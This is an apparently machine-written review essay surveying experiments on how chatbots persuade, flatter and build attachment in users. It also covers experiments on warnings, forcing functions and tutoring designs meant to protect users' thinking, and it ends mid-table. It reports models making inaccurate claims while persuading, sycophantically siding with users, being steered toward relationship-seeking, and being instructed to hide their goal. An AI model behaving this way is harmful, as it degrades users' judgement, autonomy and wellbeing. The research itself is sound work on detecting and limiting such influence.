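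These results do not measure outcome harm directly. Someone who moves money into the safer fund may be better off, and the researchers could not ethically have caused real losses. The results do show that the model can influence people, which is a necessary condition for outcome harm.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated what makes a chatbot persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers told the models to change people's views, and compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and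 moved opinion by about 9 points.

A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41 per cent more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained. The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 |
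| A later release of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Sending the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The third method resembles the preference-based training behind sycophancy, except that the reward model predicts changes of mind instead of approval. For each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the effect of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so an organisation with little money could build a strongly persuasive chatbot.

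Personal information made surprisingly little difference, given how much critics of hypernudges worry about software that finds each person's weaknesses. The models received people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics. That is much less than an assistant learns from months of private conversations. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a conflicting study by Matz and colleagues (2024), in which messages that matched readers' psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, so the danger of tailoring remains plausible but unproven.

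Facts mattered more, with each additional checkable claim associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Telling the models to give information worked better than telling them to use storytelling or to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. According to Akbulut and colleagues, experiments by Lin and colleagues (2025) with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland likewise found that chatbots persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

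The models' claims were often inaccurate. The researchers checked them using a language model that could search the web and whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 release of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when the researchers told it to argue from information and 78 per cent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22 claims per conversation, about 30 per cent of them inaccurate. The researchers estimate that these combinations moved people who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

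### Whether a stream of facts respects reasoning

Arguing from facts seems at first to be the opposite of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that they can scrutinise. A voter who changes her mind about a rail project after learning its cost has reasoned well, even if the figure came from software.

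However, nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, or one every 25 seconds, and in the most persuasive conditions six or seven of them would be wrong. The voter also can't see which facts the model left out, and a one-sided list can mislead her even if every item on it is true.

Falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it did not persuade people better. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the researchers also found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Developers could therefore probably require accuracy without making a model less persuasive.

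Researchers could apply the earlier test of repairing people's reasoning by giving half the participants time, a search engine and the best case for the other side. If most of the change in opinion remained, the reasons had produced it. Researchers could also replace the relevant facts with the same number of trivial ones. If the trivial facts persuaded people equally well, people were treating the number of claims as a sign that the case was strong. These experiments included neither comparison, so they don't show how much of the persuasion was rational.

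These experiments justify two requirements. Developers should measure a system's accuracy while it is arguing for a position, because a test with neutral questions would miss the drop in accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. On a contested question, the system should begin with its few strongest reasons, give a source for each, include the main reason against, and provide more detail if asked. Testers can count the claims in each reply and check whether the sources support them.

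### Flattery and the user's judgement

Flatterers, unlike persuaders, agree with what someone already thinks. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people, and found that the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. They chose only posts in which readers had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

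Tests that only check whether a model agrees with false statements miss much of its flattery. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user while contradicting them.

The researchers then measured how such replies affect people. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version in *Science* added a third, bringing the total to 2,405. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive flattering or non-flattering replies. The table shows how the flattered group differed from the other.

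| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read advice about an imagined conflict, in a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Read advice about an imagined conflict, supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

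In the live chats, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. They are modest, but they followed a single eight-turn conversation, and the flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The effect may have occurred because the flattering replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often.

The live experiment has two weaknesses. Participants described their own conflicts, so nobody knows how many were in the wrong, and some may have been right to feel surer. The experiment also had no group that thought about their conflicts without AI, so it is unclear whether flattery made people's judgement worse or the non-flattering chatbot made it better.

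In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out the missing comparison and include it in their own experiment. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as dividing savings between investments or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sharing a little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, talk to an ordinary model, or talk to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

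The ordinary model flattered people, raising 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But chatting with it brought those who leaned towards generosity and those who leaned against it closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. People also became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic model reduced the convergence between the two groups, but did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected AI advice to drive people apart.

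The two sets of results are compatible. Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence where the model gave more opposing arguments and objective facts, which suggests that useful information can outweigh a flattering slant. A model advising on investments can draw on plenty of outside information, but a model advising someone about a quarrel with their sister has only that person's side of the story and little to correct them with. Flattery probably does the most harm in such conflicts, though no experiment has yet directly compared advice on quarrels and investments and included a group that uses no AI.

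Other experiments suggest that flattery also affects how people see themselves and each other. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title states its finding, compares a flattering model with both a neutral one and one that challenges the user, which makes it easier to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

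### How much flattery people want

Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than non-flattering ones, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on ratings can amplify this preference.

People seem to prefer flattery to plain criticism, but they don't seem to want more of it than current models already supply. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users found an objective persona less satisfying than a strongly flattering one and gave it a lower average score for respect (3.66 compared with 4.47). But the flattering personas did no better than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

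Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models and found no rise in sycophancy over time, which makes a race towards ever more flattering chatbots less likely. But the present level is already a problem, because Cheng and colleagues found that people were surer of themselves and less willing to apologise at roughly that level.

Developers can reduce flattery without making their systems cold. In the experiment that varied tone, flattering content had the same effect on people's judgement whether the wording was warm or machine-like. A reply can be kind to someone who has quarrelled with their sister and still ask how she might describe the quarrel. Testers can give a system written accounts of conflicts in which human readers clearly blamed the writer, then count how often it takes the writer's side and how often it mentions the other person's view.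 Cheng and colleagues caution that the human answers in their study probably reflect American norms, so developers will also need cases and judges from other countries.

### Attachment over four weeks

Warmth may matter more for attachment than for judgement, and attachment takes longer to study. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

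The differences between the groups were very small. After the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than those who typed, and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. People talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average and typed for 4.4. The product caused this difference, so adjusting for it can distort the comparison. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

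Most worryingly, heavier users in the trial ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may cause loneliness, or lonely people may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues warn that the small average falls in loneliness and socialising could reflect holidays or the season. A regulator could not use this evidence to justify a cap on daily use.

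In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot running on Llama-3.1-70B sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers identified a direction in those numbers that corresponds to behaviour such as joking, expressing emotions, claiming personal experiences and confiding in the user. Adding this direction made the model friendlier, and subtracting it made the model colder. The researchers could set the strength precisely, and they created five versions ranging from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

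In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed emotional or political topics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and returned a month later.

In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and came to like the colder ones more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they wanted AI companionship in future about 6 points more. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually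 go together, but someone can use their phone more and more often while enjoying it less.

In the main trial, 23 per cent of all participants showed this pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, one more person will develop the pattern. When the relationship-seeking version also discusses emotional topics, as a companion app would, the estimate is one in 11. The pattern is an early sign of possible dependence, not a diagnosis of addiction.

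The friendly versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or on their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others. People who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The political conversations seemed to improve people's mood, so the researchers think the emotional group may have missed that benefit rather than been directly harmed. The trial tested a general model, so it doesn't rule out benefits from software designed for therapy. It does support the earlier requirement that makers of companion apps test whether their products relieve loneliness.

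Attachment was strongest at a moderate dose of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, fairly close to that peak. But almost 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse for doing so, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions, so a rule requiring all chatbots to be as cold as possible would be a mistake. Developers also can't learn from the trial which friendly behaviour to remove, because the researchers increased all of them together. Jokes may be harmless and claims of personal experience harmful, for example, but finding out would take a trial that varied each separately.

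Developers of systems that people use every day should compare versions after at least four weeks, and ask about distress at stopping as well as enjoyment. A developer who chose after one session would pick a friendly version for its 11-point lead, without seeing most of that lead disappear. In the second trial, a single conversation had no lasting effect on people's wish for AI companionship, so a short test could miss that risk.

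### Longer use, higher stakes and newer models

Over four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found that people's enjoyment of the chatbot fell while their distress at parting from it grew. Such relationships may last for years, and the results don't show what happens after the trial. People might drift away if their enjoyment kept falling, or find it increasingly hard to leave if their distress kept growing. Only longer trials or records of real use can settle this.

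The stakes were also low. Akbulut and colleagues' participants risked bonuses of a few pounds or dollars, and Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would apologise but did not check whether they did. Someone choosing a real pension might check the chatbot's claims more carefully. But a frightened or grieving person might be easier to sway than a volunteer in an online study, and researchers can't ethically try to manipulate people in a crisis.

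Laboratory conditions can make an effect look too large or too small. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in political discussions they might never have had otherwise, so their chatbots would probably change fewer minds in ordinary life. Attachment may well be stronger outside the laboratory. Fang and colleagues' volunteers talked to a chatbot for little more than five minutes a day on average, whereas a lonely person may talk to a companion app for hours.

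All the main experiments used models that developers have since replaced with more capable ones. Later training can also make a model considerably more persuasive while its name stays the same, as happened between the two releases of GPT-4o. A test result therefore applies only to the release tested, and developers should repeat their tests whenever they retrain a system.

Experiments with thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every small update, so developers will want to use simulated users as well. Akbulut and colleagues found that the steered model used manipulative cues in 64.5 per cent of its replies to simulated participants, more than twice the rate with real ones, but in both settings it used them far more often than the unsteered model. These results suggest that developers can use simulations to detect when an update has made a system more manipulative, but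 still have to test it on people to find out how many it would sway.

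## Controlled experiments on designs meant to protect thinking

Developers can reduce an assistant's influence by retraining it or by changing the features around the model. For example, they can add a warning, make people answer a question before they accept a draft, give pupils hints instead of solutions, or show users how heavily they rely on the tool. In randomized experiments, several of these features made no difference, although they are easy to add and sound sensible.

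### Opinions that arrive with autocomplete

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others wrote with an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. The researchers had secretly set it to argue that social media is either good or bad for society. The posts, which 500 other people judged, moved towards the assistant's side, and so did the writers' own answers in a later survey.

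The slant was probably stronger than a commercial product would have. When writers argued firmly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to shift to their side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of its assigned opinion just before the writer's latest sentence.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, some of them from the same team, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments beforehand. The rest received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests and could be accepted with the tab key. On a five-point scale, this group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the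 people who wrote alone. They also moved further than those who had read the list, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. About 30 per cent of them accepted no suggested words but still shifted their opinions, so a test that counts only accepted suggestions will miss part of the influence.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, a team member, as saying that "nothing helped". About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete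 may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or have one side's arguments fresher in their minds. The experiments can't separate these, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers lack a detailed account of how suggestions bring new ideas into a text. If either of the first two is right, a warning before writing won't help, because the writer still ends up with a slanted essay. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. A text editor could have everyone do the same by withholding suggestions until they have written a sentence or two, but neither experiment tested this.

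### Labels that name the machine, and notices that name its goal

A label saying that AI wrote a text is the simplest warning. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed it.

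Earlier results looked more favourable to labels. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments significantly less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can rate an argument lower and still change their minds just as much, so persuasiveness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring opinions before and after.

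*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared such a label with a fuller notice. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone and was given no information about which notice the person had seen.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side, in points out of 100 |
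|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. In every group, 98 or 99 per cent knew they had talked to an AI. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. People who read it reported arguing back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The notice revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to hide its goal all at once, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

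A more general warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present one side of an issue selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 per cent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no measurable additional effect, and trust in AI generally did not fall significantly. The reduction looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the change by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where its effect on its own narrowly missed statistical significance.

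Halving persuasion does not necessarily improve judgement. People who discount everything a chatbot tells them also discount what is true, and Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-checking model rated most claims by such chatbots as accurate. Neither study measured whether warned participants became better at separating sound claims from unsound ones, which Orchinik and Rand name as a task for future research. The case for disclosing a persuasive goal therefore rests partly on the argument that hiding it is unfair.

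### Why a warning does little against flattery

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, one with no banner and three with a banner that stayed above the chat. Of those three, the first read only that the chatbot was AI, the second read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third read the same warning plus a line about harm to relationships and well-being.

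The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But these people were about as sure that they were in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the conflict. The margins of error don't rule out a benefit of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment also had no group with a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it isn't possible to tell how much the flattery influenced people in the first place. Even so, a developer who relied on a banner would have changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than its effect on them.

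People can reject a political persuader's claims about the world and keep their original opinion. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against the participant's own view unless that view was near the middle, so resisting was also the comfortable choice. Someone who resists flattery, however, has to give up the pleasant belief that they behaved well. Ibrahim and colleagues also report that their warnings left people feeling just as understood and cared for as before. The topic doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they also cite work by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings failed to stop flattering chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. No single experiment has yet tested the same warning against persuasion, flattery and autocomplete.

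Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the chatbot instead, so that it brings in several perspectives or asks questions before it validates anything.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function makes people reason before they can proceed. Medicine and aviation used them first, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs" where doctors must consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in 2021. People in their study relied less on wrong suggestions with forcing functions than with ordinary explanations of the AI's reasoning, but they tended to find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

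Many AI tools now show a plan before they carry out a task, which gives users a chance to catch a mistake early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help them to do so. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step. Each person first judged whether the work was ready to use, then met one of four designs, and then gave a final verdict with written feedback:

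- **Assumptions:** they chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted.
- **What-if:** they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.
- **Neither:** they clicked a button marked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked the button, which is the comparison a designer needs. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the button group, reversing their ranking. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that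 the assumptions question reduces overreliance, but their results show only that it did better than the what-if questions before adjustment.

Overall mental workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, though people found the two exercises together more demanding than the assumptions question alone. They also rated the combination most helpful, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if questions, and one wanted neither, saying that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process".

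Compulsory questions can be criticized as paternalistic, and these results are too weak to refute that criticism. A forcing function seems easier to justify for a single recommendation that could do serious harm than for every plan an assistant produces. Buçinca and colleagues studied something closer to the first case.

### Hints instead of answers

Teachers have a better reason to withhold answers, since pupils do exercises in order to learn. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT, with a version whose guardrails steered it towards hints, or without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that students with the unrestricted version did better during practice than those without AI, but worse in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. They didn't notice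 that they had learned less. The guardrails prevented this loss but did not raise exam scores above those of students who had practised without AI.

*PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) cites randomised trials with 1,222 people by Liu and colleagues (2026), which also found less persistence and worse performance once AI help ended. But withholding answers has drawbacks too. Maier and colleagues point to research in which it discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system, and pupils who want a solution can open another chatbot.

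A chatbot that asks questions may suit subjects where there is no correct answer to withhold. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) compared three groups of 90 secondary pupils who studied how a community should respond to climate change. One group worked with an AI that pressed them for evidence, raised the interests of people they had overlooked and refused to decide for them. Another followed the same steps with printed questions, and the third had ordinary lessons. The AI group's reasoning improved most, and the pupils in that group who more often checked the AI's claims against their sources made larger gains. But Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between classes or teachers may explain part of the result. The AI group also had a short lesson on checking an AI's claims, which may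 have helped by itself.

AI tutors can teach well when developers design them to. Maier and colleagues cite research in which tutors instructed to follow good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class, and in which AI-written mathematics hints helped students about as much as hints from human tutors. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have learning modes that emphasise guiding questions.

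Other results they cite are less encouraging. A review of coding studies found that generative AI made people more productive while they used it but had no significant effect on what they learned. In another study, access to a language model made no difference on average, but people who had it generate solutions tended to understand less, while those who asked for explanations tended to understand more. This is only an association, since those who asked for explanations may have been more able or interested from the start, and those who asked for solutions may already have been stuck. Researchers have to vary what learners ask for to find out whether the kind of request matters.

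### Showing people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues tried to protect people's thinking while leaving every kind of help available. In August 2026, they had 704 adults in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-question test without AI. One group practised alone. The others had an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked.

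Some participants saw brief feedback after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and gave them something to watch for in their understanding of the next problems. It did not include advice to ask for less help. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback because it concerns people's awareness of their own thinking. A second group could instead earn points for effort. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no help or only guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. A third group had both features, and a fourth had neither.

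Feedback reduced the odds that someone would request the full answer to a problem by 53 per cent and raised the odds that they would get a test question right by 51 per cent. The changes look smaller in absolute terms. People without feedback requested the full answer to about one problem in six, compared with about one in nine for people with feedback. Average test scores rose from about 60 to 66 per cent, or about a third of a question on a six-question test. The reward for effort had no significant effect on either outcome.

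The evidence for feedback is promising but limited. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test scores, where 1 means no effect. The results are statistically significant because the researchers chose in advance to use one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone makes such feedback compulsory.

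The feedback seems to have worked by breaking a habit of requesting full answers. After requesting one full answer, people without feedback requested the next one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for people with it. The feedback did not make people significantly better at predicting their own scores, so they may have taken it as a reminder and gained little insight into what they knew. People with the reward used the assistant less for help of any kind, including guidance, even though asking for guidance did not lose them points.

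Similar feedback might help writers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an interface that shows people, as they type, how closely their text resembles an AI's suggestion. In a small think-aloud study, participants used the display to decide when to paraphrase and how much influence they wanted the AI to have. But a writer can lower the similarity score by rewording the AI's argument, and the study did not test whether participants thought more independently. In the controlled part of the research, people's texts followed the AI most closely when it supplied a finished answer instead of an outline.

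### How much harm offloading does

These protections are worthwhile only if handing work to AI does some harm. One widely discussed sign of harm comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent before.

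Doctors may have lost some skill, but critics have pointed out other explanations. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, though one would expect both to fall if the doctors had become worse.

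*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), gives even weaker support for lasting harm. Fifty-four people wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or unaided, while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. Connections between brain regions were weakest in the language model group, and in the first session 83 per cent of that group could not quote accurately from the essay they had just written. A later comment by Kohrs and colleagues (2026) documents problems with the study's analysis and reporting. Weaker brain activity may also mean only that the task was easier. Alam points to a more useful result, that people who first wrote unaided and then got ChatGPT did better than those who used it throughout. This fits Naaman's habit of writing his own thoughts first, though the sample is too small to be conclusive.

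Research on older tools, by contrast, mostly links them to better thinking. Two reviews of classroom experiments, covering 79 and 54 studies, found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. People may still have become worse at mental arithmetic, as Buijsman and colleagues say. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That doesn't prove that technology protects older adults, since people whose minds are failing may stop using computers.

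Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will break this pattern. It might, because a chatbot can work out which sums to do as well as do them, while a calculator leaves the first step to the user. In a partial parallel, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

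The best-supported harm is that people learning a skill tend to learn less of it when they receive finished answers. Access to AI alone need not cause this. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people who practised with the assistant but without feedback or rewards scored 62 per cent on the test, compared with 65 per cent for people who practised alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Fewer than 40 per cent of that AI group ever asked for a full answer. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI did lower later scores, and 61 per cent of participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers.

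Evidence that adults lose skills they already have is much weaker. Most of these studies also measured fractions, school mathematics or the detection of growths. None followed adults to see whether they became worse at weighing reasons for their own decisions. The three-month trial of unaided judgement proposed earlier would test this.

### Requirements with experimental support

Three requirements have some support, each in a particular kind of task.

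| Requirement | Where experiments support it | How to test it in a product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers tell users before a conversation if a system has instructions to persuade them | Political conversations with a chatbot | Give the notice to a random half of users; opinions should shift less, and users should reject more false claims without rejecting more true ones |
| A tutor gives hints by default, and the full answer only on an explicit request | Mathematics practice | Compare pupils who used the tutor with pupils who practised alone, in a later exam without AI |
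| A tutor shows learners how much of the work they have handed over | Fraction practice, in one experiment | Switch the feedback on for a random half of pupils for a term, then compare requests for full answers and unaided scores |

The notice about persuasion has the strongest evidence, because two independent teams found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them roughly halved its effect. The notice depends on the developer or campaign telling the truth, so auditors need to compare it with the system's actual instructions. People may also stop reading the notice after seeing it many times, and neither team tested repeated exposure.

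AI labels still serve honesty where people might mistake a machine for a person, but developers shouldn't count on them to protect against persuasion, or on banners and warnings to protect against flattery and biased autocomplete. In those tasks the requirement has to apply to the model's output. For a writing assistant, testers can ask volunteers for their opinions on disputed questions, have some write with suggestions and others without, and ask for their opinions again some days later. If only the group with suggestions has moved towards one side, the developer must correct the slant before release. Developers could also try showing suggestions on such questions only after the writer has stated a view, and use the same test to find out whether this helps.

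## Records of systems in use and reported cases

Researchers have to study records of real use to find out how often people encounter harmful influence in ordinary life, because in an experiment they decide what volunteers discuss and for how long. But the users in these records were not randomly assigned to a system, so someone who changed while using a chatbot might have changed anyway.

People often ask chatbots questions where influence matters. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI data showing that practical advice has become the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1 per cent. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an internal document that an employee gave the New York Times. The document estimates that users seek life advice in about 15 per cent of conversations,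 and that nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looking for situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. "Situational" means that this is assessed within the person's circumstances. For example, a prisoner has few options but can still understand them and choose by his own values.

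Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland when endangered species live there. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, even though she cares more about wildlife. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness, but harms the patient only by acting against what the patient sees as their own interests. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the user showed signs of it in the same conversation, for example by regretting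 a message or acting on a false belief.

Language models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a grade of "moderate" meets it even when the human chose "severe".

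| Kind of distortion | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms a user's belief in a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
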